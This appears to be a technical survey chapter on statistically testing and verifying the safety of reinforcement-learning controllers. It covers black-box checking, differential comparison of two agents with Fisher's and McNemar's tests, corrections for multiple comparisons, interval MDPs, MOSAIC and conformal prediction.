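*Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) measured how well black-box checking finds faults. The experiments used 77 deterministic models, learned earlier from real network software and industrial controllers, with 310 known requirement violations. Black-box checking found 304 of these violations in at least one of 50 runs with different random seeds. For the 118 violations in systems that could also be learned completely, it needed 4,047 queries on average, compared with 251,733 when the full model was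 learned first.

Very inaccurate models were often good enough to find violations. When black-box checking found a violation, the hypothesis had 17 states on average, while the systems averaged 210. One industrial controller had 3,966 states, but hypotheses with about 14 states were enough to reveal violations of 5 of its 17 requirements. Pellen and colleagues also compared black-box checking with testing based only on the requirements, using 48 violations that were relatively easy to find. Black-box checking found all 48, while the other method found 32 despite being allowed ten times as many tests.

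Rough substitutes other than automata can also guide a search. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces a neural controller during the search with a short program made of one or a few linear rules. The program runs much faster than the network but doesn't reproduce it exactly. On eight control systems, the tool found a single violation 12.8 times faster than a leading search tool that ran the network itself. A violation found with the substitute should count only if the real controller reproduces it.

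The experiments of Pellen and colleagues also show that a requirement can be violated even when the method finds no fault. On average, a repetition found 278 of the 310 violations and missed about one in ten, in some cases because the search had reached a limit on the number of test steps. Black-box checking also saves few queries when there is no violation to find. For systems that satisfied at least one of their requirements, it took on average 92 per cent as many queries to finish as learning the complete model. Even that figure leaves out a final equivalence check, which Pellen and colleagues could skip because they already knew the true models.

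## Comparing the safety of two controllers

Developers often have to choose between two controllers, such as the current version and a retrained one. A tester can put both in the same situations and compare how often they fail, without first showing that either meets a fixed limit. *Differential Safety Testing of Deep RL Agents Enabled by Automata Learning* (Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) bases such comparisons on learned automata. A 2024 conference paper by Tappler and colleagues combines differential testing with CASTLE, and Muškardin's thesis describes the procedure in detail.

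### What a relative claim needs

Muškardin compares agents because a failed run doesn't show whether the controller caused the failure. If the lander is already falling sideways when it enters the region of interest, perhaps no controller could save it. A failure probability of 20 per cent from that region may therefore be poor or the best any controller can achieve. If another controller fails in only 5 per cent of runs from the same region, most of the first controller's failures were avoidable. Anand, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, address the same problem with AIProbe, a tool that uses differential testing to distinguish failures caused by an agent's own errors from failures on tasks that even an ideal agent could not complete.

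A comparison also tolerates measurement errors that affect both controllers equally. If a crash detector misses one crash in five for both, the controller that crashes more often still has the higher measured crash rate. An error that favours one controller biases the comparison. For instance, a simulator with too little wind may make a controller that copes badly with gusts look safer than it is.

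Comparing two controllers requires weaker assumptions, but it shows only which one is safer, not whether either is safe enough to use. A controller that crashes in 20 per cent of runs is safer than one that crashes in 40 per cent, but both are too dangerous to fly. A comparison can also take more episodes than testing one controller against a fixed limit. At the 5 per cent significance level, 2,995 episodes without a failure are enough to show that a controller fails in fewer than one episode in 1,000. At the same level, a tester needs about 23,500 episodes with each controller to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a failure probability of 0.001 from one of 0.002.

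### From recordings to a steering policy

CASTLE uses its learned automaton to compute how to reach the region where both controllers will be tested. It first reduces the number of state variables. Linear discriminant analysis can do this automatically by finding the weighted sums of variables that best separate the states in which the agent chose different actions. Alternatively, a person can pick features by hand and use small decision trees to check that they predict the agent's action about as well as the full state does. Picking features by hand took a few hours in Muškardin's case studies.

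CASTLE then rescales the data and applies k-means clustering, which assigns each state to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. It used 1,024 centres for Lunar Lander and 128 for Cartpole, where a moving cart must keep a pole upright. The automaton that IOALERGIA learns from the clustered runs can have several states for one cluster. For example, in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must drive out of a valley, the automata had 28 to 52 states for 16 clusters.

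PRISM then computes the policy most likely to complete the task in the automaton. In each round of refinement, CASTLE runs this policy for 50 episodes, and Lunar Lander took 25 rounds. The craft's automaton state is often unclear during a flight, so CASTLE keeps up to four candidates. Candidates whose cluster centre is close to the craft's real position get more weight, and CASTLE draws the next action at random according to the weighted votes.

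With automatically chosen variables, the best resulting lander policy landed in 35 per cent of episodes on average, compared with 81 per cent for hand-picked features. Muškardin nevertheless used the automatic version for the comparison tests, where the steering only has to reach a chosen cluster. CASTLE refined the automaton for each target cluster with up to six further rounds of 100 episodes.

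### Choosing the clusters

Muškardin selects clusters by importance, a measure based on the Q-function of one of the agents. For a state $s$ and an action $a$, $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's own estimate of the total future reward if it takes $a$ in $s$. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and the worst action:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a).$$

If firing the main engine is expected to earn 80 points and doing nothing is expected to earn 20, the importance is 60. If all actions are expected to earn about the same, because the craft is either safe or beyond saving, the importance is close to 0. A cluster's importance is the sum of these values over all visits to it in 1,000 recorded episodes, and testing covers the ten clusters with the highest sums.

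Because importance is summed over visits, frequently visited clusters can outrank more critical ones. A cluster with 500 visits of importance 2 scores 1,000, while one with ten visits of importance 60 scores 600. The ten selected clusters may therefore not be the ten most dangerous. The Q-function also comes from a single agent, so if its values for a dangerous state are wrong, that state's importance will be wrong too.

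### The test runs

Each test run starts as a steered flight, and one of the two agents takes over once the craft enters the target cluster. The agents alternate, but an inconclusive run doesn't count and the same agent tries again, so both get the same number of counted runs.

The rule for discarding runs is fair because it depends only on what happened before an agent took over. Discarding runs based on what the agent did afterwards could bias the result. For example, if a tester discarded every run in which the lander timed out, the comparison would not count the failures of a controller that hovers until time runs out.

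Each run has its own steered flight, so the two agents start from different states. But these states come from the same distribution, even if the automaton is inaccurate. If the two agents are equally likely to fail from that distribution, any difference between their failure counts is due to chance.

### Fisher's exact test

Muškardin decides whether a difference could be due to chance with a two-sided Fisher's exact test at a significance level of 0.05. Suppose the old controller crashes in 12 of 200 runs and the new one in 3 of 200. Fisher's test takes the total of 15 crashes as given and asks how they would divide if the two controllers were equally safe. Every way of distributing 15 crashes over the 400 runs would then be equally likely, so the probability that exactly $k$ of them belong to the old controller is

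$$\Pr(X=k)=\frac{\binom{200}{k}\binom{200}{15-k}}{\binom{400}{15}}.$$

Adding the values for $k=12$ to $15$ gives 0.016. A division at least this uneven in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.032. This is below 0.05, so the tester can report a significant difference. If the old controller had crashed one time fewer (11 against 3), the p-value would have been 0.053 and the difference would not have been significant.

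The estimated difference is 4.5 percentage points, with an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.8 to 8.2. For the new controller alone, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure probability is 3.8 per cent. The data therefore support the claim that the new controller is safer in this cluster, but they do not rule out a failure probability almost four times a limit of 1 per cent.

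The new controller may also be worse in ordinary use. Suppose the cluster accounts for 5 per cent of operation, and the true failure probability there is 6 per cent for the old controller and 1.5 per cent for the new one. Elsewhere, the old controller fails in 0.1 per cent of episodes and the new one in 0.5 per cent. Overall, the old controller fails in about 0.4 per cent of episodes and the new one in 0.55 per cent. A comparison based on selected clusters applies to ordinary use only if it is weighted by operational frequency, as an absolute claim must be.

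### Testing until a difference appears

Fisher's test is exact when the number of runs is fixed in advance. The procedure in Muškardin's thesis instead applies it after every counted run and stops at the first significant difference, or after 8,000 runs. This is the same mistake as recomputing a confidence interval until it looks good. With an ordinary large-sample test, testing at ten evenly spaced points raises the chance of a false alarm from 5 to about 19 per cent. Fisher's test is somewhat stricter, but with thousands of tests the real chance must be several times the nominal 5 per cent. Stopping at the first significant result also tends to exaggerate the difference, because the runs end when the counts happen to be far apart.

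Betting tests, which Snyder and colleagues use to compare robot controllers, let the tester check the results after every run. A simple version pairs each run of the old controller with the next run of the new one and ignores pairs in which both runs have the same outcome. If the controllers are equally safe and only one run in a pair crashes, it is equally likely to be either controller's. The tester starts with one pound and multiplies the total by 1.6 whenever only the old controller crashes and by 0.4 whenever only the new one does. The average of the two factors is 1, so if the old controller is no worse than the new one, the chance of ever reaching 20 pounds is at most 5 per cent.

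Seven crashes in a row by the old controller alone would be enough to pass 20 pounds. In the example of 12 crashes against 3, with no pair in which both crash, the tester ends with $1.6^{12}\times 0.4^{3}$, or about 18 pounds, just short of 20, although the stake may have passed 20 earlier, depending on the order of the crashes. Fisher's test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.016 for the same data, well below 0.05. The betting test needs stronger evidence because it lets the tester look at the results at any time.

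### DQN against PPO

Muškardin compared two publicly available agents for each of two tasks, Lunar Lander and Cartpole. One agent was trained with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns a Q-function and takes the action with the highest value, and the other with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly.

| | Lunar Lander | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, DQN | 280.2 | 200 |
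| Average reward, PPO | 283.5 | 200 |
| Clusters tested | 10 | 10 |
| Clusters with a significant difference | 8 | 6 |
| Agent that failed more often in those clusters | PPO | DQN |

The agents earn nearly the same average reward, with the PPO lander slightly ahead. Muškardin concludes that the tests give a more fine-grained evaluation and show which agent is safer. Muškardin also describes the agents as guaranteed to reach the tested clusters, because the clusters were built from states observed in simulations of these agents. The thesis gives no bound on either agent's failure probability and no guarantee that the ranking holds outside those clusters.

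Because of the repeated looks, some of the 14 significant results could be false alarms, so their direction is better evidence than their individual p-values. The eight lander results all favor one agent, and the six Cartpole results all favor one agent. If the agents were equally likely to fail in every cluster, each false alarm would be equally likely to favor either agent, and the probability of all the results agreeing would be 1 in 128 for the lander and 1 in 32 for Cartpole. The lander agents therefore very probably differ in at least some of these clusters, and the Cartpole agents probably do too.

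The comparison may also be biased, because the DQN agent's visits and Q-function determined which clusters were tested. Muškardin notes that this may favour or disfavour DQN. An advantage seems more likely, since an agent has usually had the most practice in the states it visits most. This could explain part of the Lunar Lander result, but in Cartpole DQN did worse despite any such advantage. A Lunar Lander run also fails if the craft times out, so the PPO agent's extra failures may not all be crashes. Each result covers only two trained networks, which is too few to compare the training algorithms.

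The failure frequencies are little guide to how the agents perform in ordinary use. In one Cartpole cluster the failure frequency was 0.92, although both agents had balanced the pole perfectly in the standard evaluation. The agents reach these clusters on their own and survive, so the steering policy must have handed over control in much harder states than the agents normally meet in the same cluster. Muškardin shows the failure frequencies in a bar chart and doesn't report how many runs each comparison took, so readers can't recompute the tests.

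### A hundred clusters at once

A tester who compares two equally safe controllers in 100 clusters, each at the 5 per cent level, should expect about five false alarms. The number is somewhat lower when failures are rare, because Fisher's test then gives false alarms less than 5 per cent of the time. If the tests are independent and each has exactly a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 99.4 per cent for 100 clusters and 40 per cent for ten, even if the tester analyses each cluster's data only once.

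The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the tests. With 100 clusters, each p-value must be at most 0.0005, so 12 crashes against 3 is no longer significant. If the new controller crashes three times in 200 runs, the old one must crash at least 20 times for the difference to be significant.

Holm's method also keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5 per cent, and it never finds fewer differences. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with $0.05/100$, the next with $0.05/99$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

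The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. It compares the $i$-th smallest p-value with a limit of $0.05\,i/100$, finds the largest p-value that is at or below its limit, and reports that cluster and every cluster with a smaller p-value. The standard proof assumes that the tests are independent, which they are if each cluster has separate runs. The following invented p-values are the six smallest of 100, and none of the other 94 meets its limit under any of the methods.

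| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000100 | 0.0005 | 0.000500 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.000400 | 0.0005 | 0.000505 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.000508 | 0.0005 | 0.000510 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 0.001200 | 0.0005 | 0.000515 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 0.002400 | 0.0005 | 0.000521 | 0.0025 |
| 6 | 0.002900 | 0.0005 | 0.000526 | 0.0030 |

Bonferroni's method gives two differences, Holm's three and Benjamini–Hochberg's all six. For developers looking for weaknesses to repair, the longer list is probably worth an occasional false alarm. Someone who wants to state publicly that the old controller is worse in a particular cluster should use Holm's limits or retest all six differences with fresh runs. With six tests, the Bonferroni limit for the new runs is 0.0083, which is far easier to meet than 0.0005.

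All three corrections assume that each test keeps to its stated error rate, so they cannot fix a p-value that was wrong to begin with. Muškardin's procedure makes no correction for the ten clusters, but applying one afterwards would not help much for this reason.

### Paired runs

In a simulator, the tester can save the state at which the steered craft enters the cluster and start both controllers from it, which Muškardin's procedure doesn't do. Pairing the runs this way prevents either controller from getting easier starting positions by chance.

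The analysis has to use the pairs. McNemar's exact test ignores every pair with equal outcomes and asks whether the others divide evenly. Take the 12 crashes and 3 crashes again, now from 200 shared starting states:

| Both crash | Only the old controller crashes | Only the new controller crashes | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 3 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 11 | 2 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.012 |
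| 3 | 9 | 0 | 0.004 |

The totals are the same in every row, but the evidence becomes stronger as more of the crashes coincide. In the last row, the new controller crashed only where the old one did too, and avoided nine of the old one's crashes. Fisher's test doesn't use which crashes coincide, so it gives a p-value of 0.032 in every row. States from which no controller can escape also drop out of McNemar's test because both controllers fail there, so unavoidable crashes don't count against either one.

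Pairing helps most when the starting state largely decides the outcome. If random gusts during the flight matter more, the two outcomes are nearly independent and pairing helps little. The tester can use the same sequence of gusts for both controllers, but once the controllers have chosen different actions, the same gust hits the two craft in different positions. The test remains valid in either case, as long as the pairs are independent of each other.

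### When there is no significant difference

With 50 runs each and no crashes by the new controller, the difference is significant under Fisher's test only if the old controller crashes at least six times. Four crashes against none gives a p-value of 0.12. If the old controller crashes in 8 per cent of runs on average and the new one never crashes, the test will detect the difference only about 21 per cent of the time. A tester who takes "no significant difference" to mean "equally safe" would therefore usually declare these two controllers equally safe, and doing fewer runs would make that error more likely.

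To show that a new controller is not much worse, the tester has to make "much worse" the null hypothesis. In a non-inferiority test with margin $m$, the hypotheses are

$$H_0: p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}}\ge m, \qquad H_1: p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}}<m.$$

The tester fixes the margin $m$ before the runs and accepts the new controller only if an upper confidence bound on the difference in crash probability is below $m$. If each controller crashes in 3 of 200 runs, the observed difference is zero, but the 95 per cent upper bound is still roughly 2 percentage points. If both controllers have a true crash probability of 1 per cent and $m$ is 1 percentage point, the tester needs about 1,220 runs with each for an 80 per cent chance of accepting the new one.

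In Muškardin's experiments, two lander clusters and four Cartpole clusters showed no significant difference between the agents. Testing in these clusters continued to the maximum, so the results are more informative than those of a short test. With nearly 4,000 counted runs per agent and a failure share of around 20 per cent, the observed difference must have been below about 1.8 percentage points. The true difference could still be up to twice that.

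If each version of a controller is compared only with the one before it, small declines can add up unnoticed. With a margin of 1 percentage point, ten updates can each be truly within the margin and still leave the tenth version almost 10 points worse than the original. Comparing every version with the same fixed reference prevents this. If the reference's own failure rate has an upper bound, the tester can also bound the new version's failure rate. For example, suppose the reference fails in fewer than 0.5 per cent of runs and the new version's failure rate is less than 0.5 points higher, each with 97.5 per cent confidence and for the same test distribution. Then the new version fails in fewer than 1 per cent of runs, with 95 per cent confidence.

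### Comparing without a learned automaton

*Learning from the Test* presents Delta, a method that creates its own second controller. Delta first runs an existing safety-testing tool, which looks for starting states that make the agent crash, and keeps the recordings of all the test runs. It then trains a new agent, the challenger, on these recordings without further contact with the environment. It starts both agents from the same states and reports an "optimality issue" whenever the challenger collects more reward.

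In five simulated tasks, Delta found an average of 2,518 cases per task in which the agent could have scored better, 50.2 per cent more than the baseline methods found. Many of these cases may have nothing to do with safety. The crashes come from the earlier phase, which involves no comparison.

Delta needs no p-value only because it assumes that the agent and the environment are deterministic. If two identical copies of a lander controller flew through independent random gusts, each would score higher about half the time. Delta's default setting counts any surplus of reward as an issue, so it would report one in about half the tests. *Learning from the Test* also argues that a challenger's failure to outperform the agent shows that the agent is already near-optimal. That conclusion is too strong, because the challenger learned only from the agent's recordings and may be a poor competitor.

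Delta needs a second agent, but a tester can also find dangerous situations by searching for a solution to the task, as Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) do for the video game *Super Mario Bros.* Their search algorithm tries sequences of actions until it completes the task, and backtracks when it gets stuck. They call the states to which it backtracks boundary states, and build safety tests that start the agent near them and record how well it escapes. If the search went on to finish the task from a boundary state, there was a way out, so the test helps show whether the agent is to blame for a failure. There is no such proof for CASTLE's clusters. But the search singles out dangerous states, so a tester can't use an agent's failure rate near them to estimate how often it fails in use.

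To evaluate performance, the same framework randomly varies the successful run to produce many different traces. It uses these traces to bring the agent into unfamiliar states, then compares the agent's average score from those states with the average score of the traces, which serve as a reference controller that needs no training.

STARLA, the method in *A Search-Based Testing Approach* (2022), also searches for faults in reinforcement-learning agents. Muškardin does not compare CASTLE with it because STARLA is designed to make failures as likely as possible, while CASTLE covers important parts of the state space, and because the two methods define failure in Cartpole differently.

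In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues test an agent in dangerous situations along a successful run and then repair it. Checking whether the repair worked also means comparing two controllers, the agent before the repair and the agent after it. Paired runs suit this comparison well, provided they start from situations not used in the repair.

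## Methods that bound the model's error

A tester who bases a safety claim on the model must bound the model's error and account for that bound in the claim. Interval models do this by putting an error range on every transition probability. MOSAIC, a verification algorithm, builds its model from the system's equations so that any error overstates the risk. Conformal prediction measures a model's errors on new runs. Interval models and MOSAIC need much stronger assumptions than direct testing, but they can support claims about untested conditions.

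### An interval for every transition

An interval MDP gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. Suppose that a share $\hat P$ of $N$ visits to a state led to a particular next state. By Hoeffding's inequality, the range

$$\hat P \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2N}}$$

misses the true probability with a chance of at most $\gamma$. Since the safety claim needs all the ranges to be right at once, the tester divides the permitted error among them. With $m$ unknown probabilities, each range may have an error of $\gamma/m$, so $\ln(2m/\gamma)$ replaces $\ln(2/\gamma)$.

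*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) divides the error this way. The formula printed in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) instead divides the width of the range by the number of transitions. This is probably a slip, because the ranges need to widen as the model grows, and this formula would narrow them.

The tester then computes the highest crash probability that any model within the ranges allows. With the controller fixed, let $V_t(s)$ be the worst-case probability of a crash within $t$ steps from state $s$. It is 1 in a crash state, and $V_0(s)$ is 0 everywhere else. For the other states,

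$$V_{t+1}(s)=\max_{P}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V_t(s'),$$

where the maximum is over all distributions $P$ that fit the ranges at $s$. Finding it is easy. Each next state first receives its lower limit, and the remaining probability goes to the most dangerous next states until they reach their upper limits.

In a small example, 1,000 flights each pass through an approach, then a steady or a fast descent, and end in a landing or a crash. Each of the three states before the outcome has two possible successors, so the range for one successor's probability determines the range for the other, and $m$ is 3. The last two columns give upper limits for 95 per cent confidence in all three ranges together.

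| Transition | Observed | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach to fast descent | 200 of 1,000 | 24.9% | 23.2% |
| Steady descent to crash | 8 of 800 | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| Fast descent to crash | 20 of 200 | 20.9% | 16.2% |

With the Hoeffding limits, the worst case is $0.751\times 0.065+0.249\times 0.209$, or about 10 per cent. The Clopper–Pearson limits reduce it to 5.4 per cent. *Certifiably Robust Policies* also recommends intervals designed for the binomial distribution, specifically Wilson intervals. But directly counting the 28 crashes in the same 1,000 flights gives an upper bound of 3.8 per cent. The interval model's bound is weaker because its worst case has all three estimates wrong in the dangerous direction at once.

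### Many states and unseen transitions

Dividing the error among many transitions widens the margin only modestly, because $m$ appears only inside a logarithm. If the 1,100-state lander automaton has 11,000 transitions, the margin at a state with 500 visits grows from 0.06 to 0.11.

Assuming that every state is at its worst loosens the bound far more. Suppose that all 2,500 recorded lander episodes had ended without a crash. With about 500 crash-free visits to each state, the tester could bound the crash probability at each state at 2 per cent per step, with 95 per cent confidence for all 1,100 states together. Over 200 steps, the worst-case crash probability is then 98 per cent, whereas counting crashes directly gives an upper bound of 0.12 per cent. If every state had a 2 per cent crash risk, 560,000 steps without a crash would be practically impossible, but the interval model treats each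 state separately, so its bound doesn't take this into account.

Many methods avoid part of this problem by assuming that the tester knows which transitions are possible. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) instead assumes a lower limit $p$ on the probability of any real transition. The chance of missing such a transition in $y$ visits is at most $(1-p)^y$. If $p$ is 0.01, about 995 visits to each of the 1,100 states are enough to rule out unseen crash transitions in all of them with 95 per cent confidence. But this value of $p$ assumes that no transition leads to a crash only once in 1,000 visits, and the tester may be worried about that kind of transition.

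*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a survey of models with uncertain probabilities, reports that a finite sample can't give a PAC guarantee, as usually defined, for requirements without a time limit, and that methods for these requirements offer only "best-effort" guarantees. This problem doesn't arise when the requirement has a time limit, such as not crashing within $T$ steps.

### When the states are not real states

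All these calculations treat visits to a state as independent trials with the same probabilities. *Certifiably Robust Policies* justifies this by the Markov property, which a learned automaton may not have. In the cluster 12 example, the crash risk was 24 per cent by one route and 6 per cent by the other. If half of 10,000 recorded visits came by each route, the estimate would be about 15 per cent and the 95 per cent Hoeffding range would be 13.6 to 16.4 per cent. Neither true value lies in that range, and more data would only narrow it around 15 per cent.

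According to *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply if the system shifts between distributions during learning. The two routes into cluster 12 cause the same problem, even though the physics never changes.

Ranges computed from the same recordings used to build the automaton also have the selection bias described earlier. Re-estimating the probabilities from fresh runs removes that bias but doesn't make the states Markovian. Interval MDPs are therefore well suited to a network protocol with known, observable states, and much less suited to clusters of a continuous system.

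For a continuous system, the ranges must cover every real state that an abstract state contains, which requires some knowledge of the dynamics. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) starts from a dynamical model with uncertain parameters and divides its state space into regions. Because of the uncertainty, each sampled outcome of an action is a set of possible next states. The method counts how many of these sets lie entirely inside a target region and how many at least overlap it, then uses the two counts to compute the ends of the range.

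### MOSAIC: computing the abstraction from the equations

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, go further and learn nothing from runs. Their algorithm, MOSAIC, needs three things:

- the neural network, which must always choose the same action in the same state;
- an exact, deterministic model of the environment that gives the next state for every state and action;
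- a fault model that gives the probability that the hardware carries out an action wrongly.

In their experiments, the fault was a "sticky" action, which the hardware executes twice with probability 0.2.

MOSAIC groups states into boxes, each defined by a range for every state variable. For a pendulum, a box might contain all angles between 0.1 and 0.2 with all angular velocities between 0 and 0.5. MOSAIC first finds which action the network chooses in each part of the box. For each action, it adds a layer to the network whose output is negative if the network chooses that action and positive otherwise, then computes bounds on this output over the box. If the upper bound is negative, the network always chooses the action in that box, and if the lower bound is positive, it never does. Otherwise, MOSAIC splits the box in half and repeats the check on each half.

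Interval arithmetic then moves each part forward by one time step, producing a new box that contains every state the pendulum could reach from the old one, and usually some that it can't. A sticky action produces two new boxes, one for executing the action once (probability 0.8) and one for executing it twice (probability 0.2). If a box contains any failure state, MOSAIC counts the whole box as a failure.

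The boxes form a finite MDP. Its choices represent the tester's ignorance of where in the box the real state lies, not decisions by the controller. PRISM computes the maximum failure probability over these choices. Bacci and Parker prove by induction on the number of steps that this maximum is at least the true failure probability from every state in the starting box.

IOALERGIA handles the same uncertainty by averaging, which gave the merged lander state a crash probability of 15 per cent. MOSAIC's rule would give 30 per cent, the higher of the two true values. That bound can't be too low, but it may be far too high for most of the box. Where it is too high to be useful, MOSAIC splits the starting box and repeats the calculation.

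Bacci and Parker tested the algorithm on a pendulum and on Cartpole. The controllers were networks with three layers of 64 neurons, trained with DQN.

| | Pendulum | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 |
| Time horizon | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| States in the initial MDP | up to about 160,000 | up to about 75,000 |
| Running time | about 50 minutes | about 30 minutes |

After 50 refinements, the pendulum's MDP had about 225,000 states. MOSAIC proved that failure within seven steps was impossible from part of the starting region, and refinement enlarged this part. For Cartpole, large parts of the starting region had bounds close to zero.

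Seven steps is a very short run, since the Cartpole agents in Muškardin's comparison kept the pole up for 200 steps. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) compares MOSAIC with listing every state to three decimal places. It shows results only up to six steps because listing the states for longer runs took more than five hours. So the boxes help, but their number still grows quickly with the length of the run.

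Bacci presents the methods in the thesis as giving stronger guarantees than testing could. They are stronger in that MOSAIC's bound has no sampling error and holds for every starting state in a region, including states that random tests would almost never select. However, the bound applies only to the system the equations describe, so the proof doesn't cover a real pendulum that has friction the equations omit, or whose actions stick 30 per cent of the time.

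Later methods relax other restrictions. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes how Bacci and Parker used interval MDPs in 2022 to handle controllers that choose actions at random, because the action probabilities can differ between states in the same box. The 2024 paper's own method does not limit the time horizon. It only queries the trained policy and builds the resulting Markov chain, but it needs an existing MDP of the environment.

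### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts with a surrogate, which is any model that predicts something about a run, such as a learned automaton or a neural network. The tester measures the surrogate's errors on fresh runs and chooses a safety margin large enough to cover most of those errors. The method requires neither equations nor Markovian states.

Take the earlier limit of 2 metres per second on the lander's touchdown speed, where negative robustness means a violation. For each of 999 fresh runs, the tester subtracts the actual robustness from the predicted one and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For 99 per cent coverage, the margin $C$ is the 990th smallest error. In general, with $K$ runs and a permitted failure rate $\delta$, it is the error with rank

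$$\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta)\rceil.$$

Suppose $C$ is 0.3 and a model checker proves that the surrogate predicts a robustness of at least 0.4 from every permitted starting state. A real violation would then require an error of more than 0.4, which is above the margin. The probability that the next run violates the requirement is therefore at most 1 per cent.

The proof uses only the ranks of the errors. If the next run and the 999 others all come independently from the same distribution, the next run's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it is among the 990 smallest with a probability of 99 per cent. (Ties can only raise this probability.) The proof does not depend on how the surrogate works or how good it is. Accordingly, Lindemann and Deshmukh's tutorial slides, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2025), list the absence of assumptions about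 the predictor as one of the method's main attractions.

An inaccurate surrogate still weakens the lower bound, because larger errors increase the margin $C$. If $C$ were 0.6 instead of 0.3, a predicted robustness of 0.4 would give a negative bound, which could not establish that the requirement holds. If a surrogate ignored the starting state and always predicted 0.4, subtracting its margin would cancel the prediction and leave the tenth-lowest robustness among the 999 real runs as the lower bound. That bound is nonnegative, and so supports the claim, if at most nine of those runs violated the requirement, which means that conformal prediction with such a surrogate amounts to counting failures.

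### What exchangeability requires

The rank argument works even if the 1,000 errors aren't independent, as long as they are exchangeable, which means that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Training the surrogate on the calibration runs breaks this condition, because its errors there will tend to be smaller than on the next run. Treating successive time steps of one flight as separate runs also breaks it, because those errors depend on each other and change systematically during the flight. A change in the wind between calibration and use breaks it too.

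A surrogate calibrated on cautious flights may be much less accurate for a controller that descends quickly. For this case, *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) fits a linear model to recorded data and calibrates the prediction errors on fresh trajectories, which gives a set of likely states for every time step. To verify another controller, it splits the prediction error into a part due to noise and a part due to the model. The noise has the same distribution under both controllers, but the model's error can depend on which states the system reaches under the new controller.

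### An average over situations

Coverage of 99 per cent is an average over all situations, so it can be lower in some of them. If 5 per cent of flights meet strong gusts, the margin could hold in all the calm flights and in only 80 per cent of the gusty ones, since $0.95\times 1+0.05\times 0.8=0.99$. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) notes that nobody can guarantee coverage for each individual input without further assumptions. Dividing each error by an estimate of how large errors usually are in that situation helps in practice, because the margin becomes wider where predictions are harder, but the guarantee is still an average. A tester who needs 99 per cent coverage in gusts has to calibrate on gusty flights separately.

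The guarantee is also an average over the calibration runs, so if many testers each drew their own 999 runs, some would get margins that are too small. When the errors vary continuously, the true coverage of one tester's margin follows a beta distribution, here $\mathrm{Beta}(990,10)$. Its mean is 99 per cent, but one tester in 20 will have coverage below about 98.4 per cent.

To have 95 per cent confidence that the coverage is at least 99 per cent, the tester has to use the 995th smallest error instead of the 990th, which follows from the exact beta distribution. Lindemann and colleagues also give a simpler correction based on Hoeffding's inequality, but its margin is infinite with 999 runs and becomes finite only with more than 15,000.

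The difference explains why conformal prediction can appear to need less data than direct testing. A 99 per cent claim that holds on average takes only 99 runs, with the largest error as the margin. If the tester wants the claim to hold with 95 per cent confidence, it takes 299 runs, the same number as the zero-failure test, so using the surrogate doesn't reduce the number of runs needed.

### Experiments with conformal prediction

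Lindemann and colleagues illustrate the method on a simulated F-16 aircraft with 16 state variables. The aircraft had to stay above 100 feet, and had to fly no faster than 650 feet per second whenever it was below 300 feet. At step 80 of 150, a recurrent neural network predicted the rest of the flight. They computed the error in the predicted robustness on 700 calibration flights and, for a target coverage of 95 per cent, set the margin to the 666th smallest error.

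The resulting lower bound on robustness was correct in 93.4 per cent of 500 repetitions. This is slightly below the target, but if the repetitions were independent, a shortfall at least this large would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

They also tried putting margins around all the predicted future states and computing the worst robustness within those margins. Coverage was well above 95 per cent, and the bounds were looser. As with interval MDPs, taking the worst case at every step makes the result more pessimistic, but this version lets an engineer see which part of the flight might violate the requirement.

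In a second Cartpole experiment, Lindemann and colleagues used no surrogate and calibrated the robustness of the real runs directly. The neural controller had to keep the pole's angle within 0.2 and the cart's position within 4.5 for 228 steps. With 100, 300 or 500 calibration runs, the average lower bound on robustness was about 0.113, so the pole stays within about 0.087 of upright in 95 per cent of runs. A pass-or-fail count of the same runs would have shown that the controller passes, but not the size of this margin. The measured coverage was between 95.0 and 95.6 per cent.

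More recent work combines conformal prediction with reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system could reach. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), the Safe Autonomous Systems group at the University of Florida and its collaborators calibrate the errors of a perception network and then analyse the dynamics and the controller symbolically. Treating the two parts separately makes sense because engineers can often write equations for a vehicle's motion but not for its camera images.

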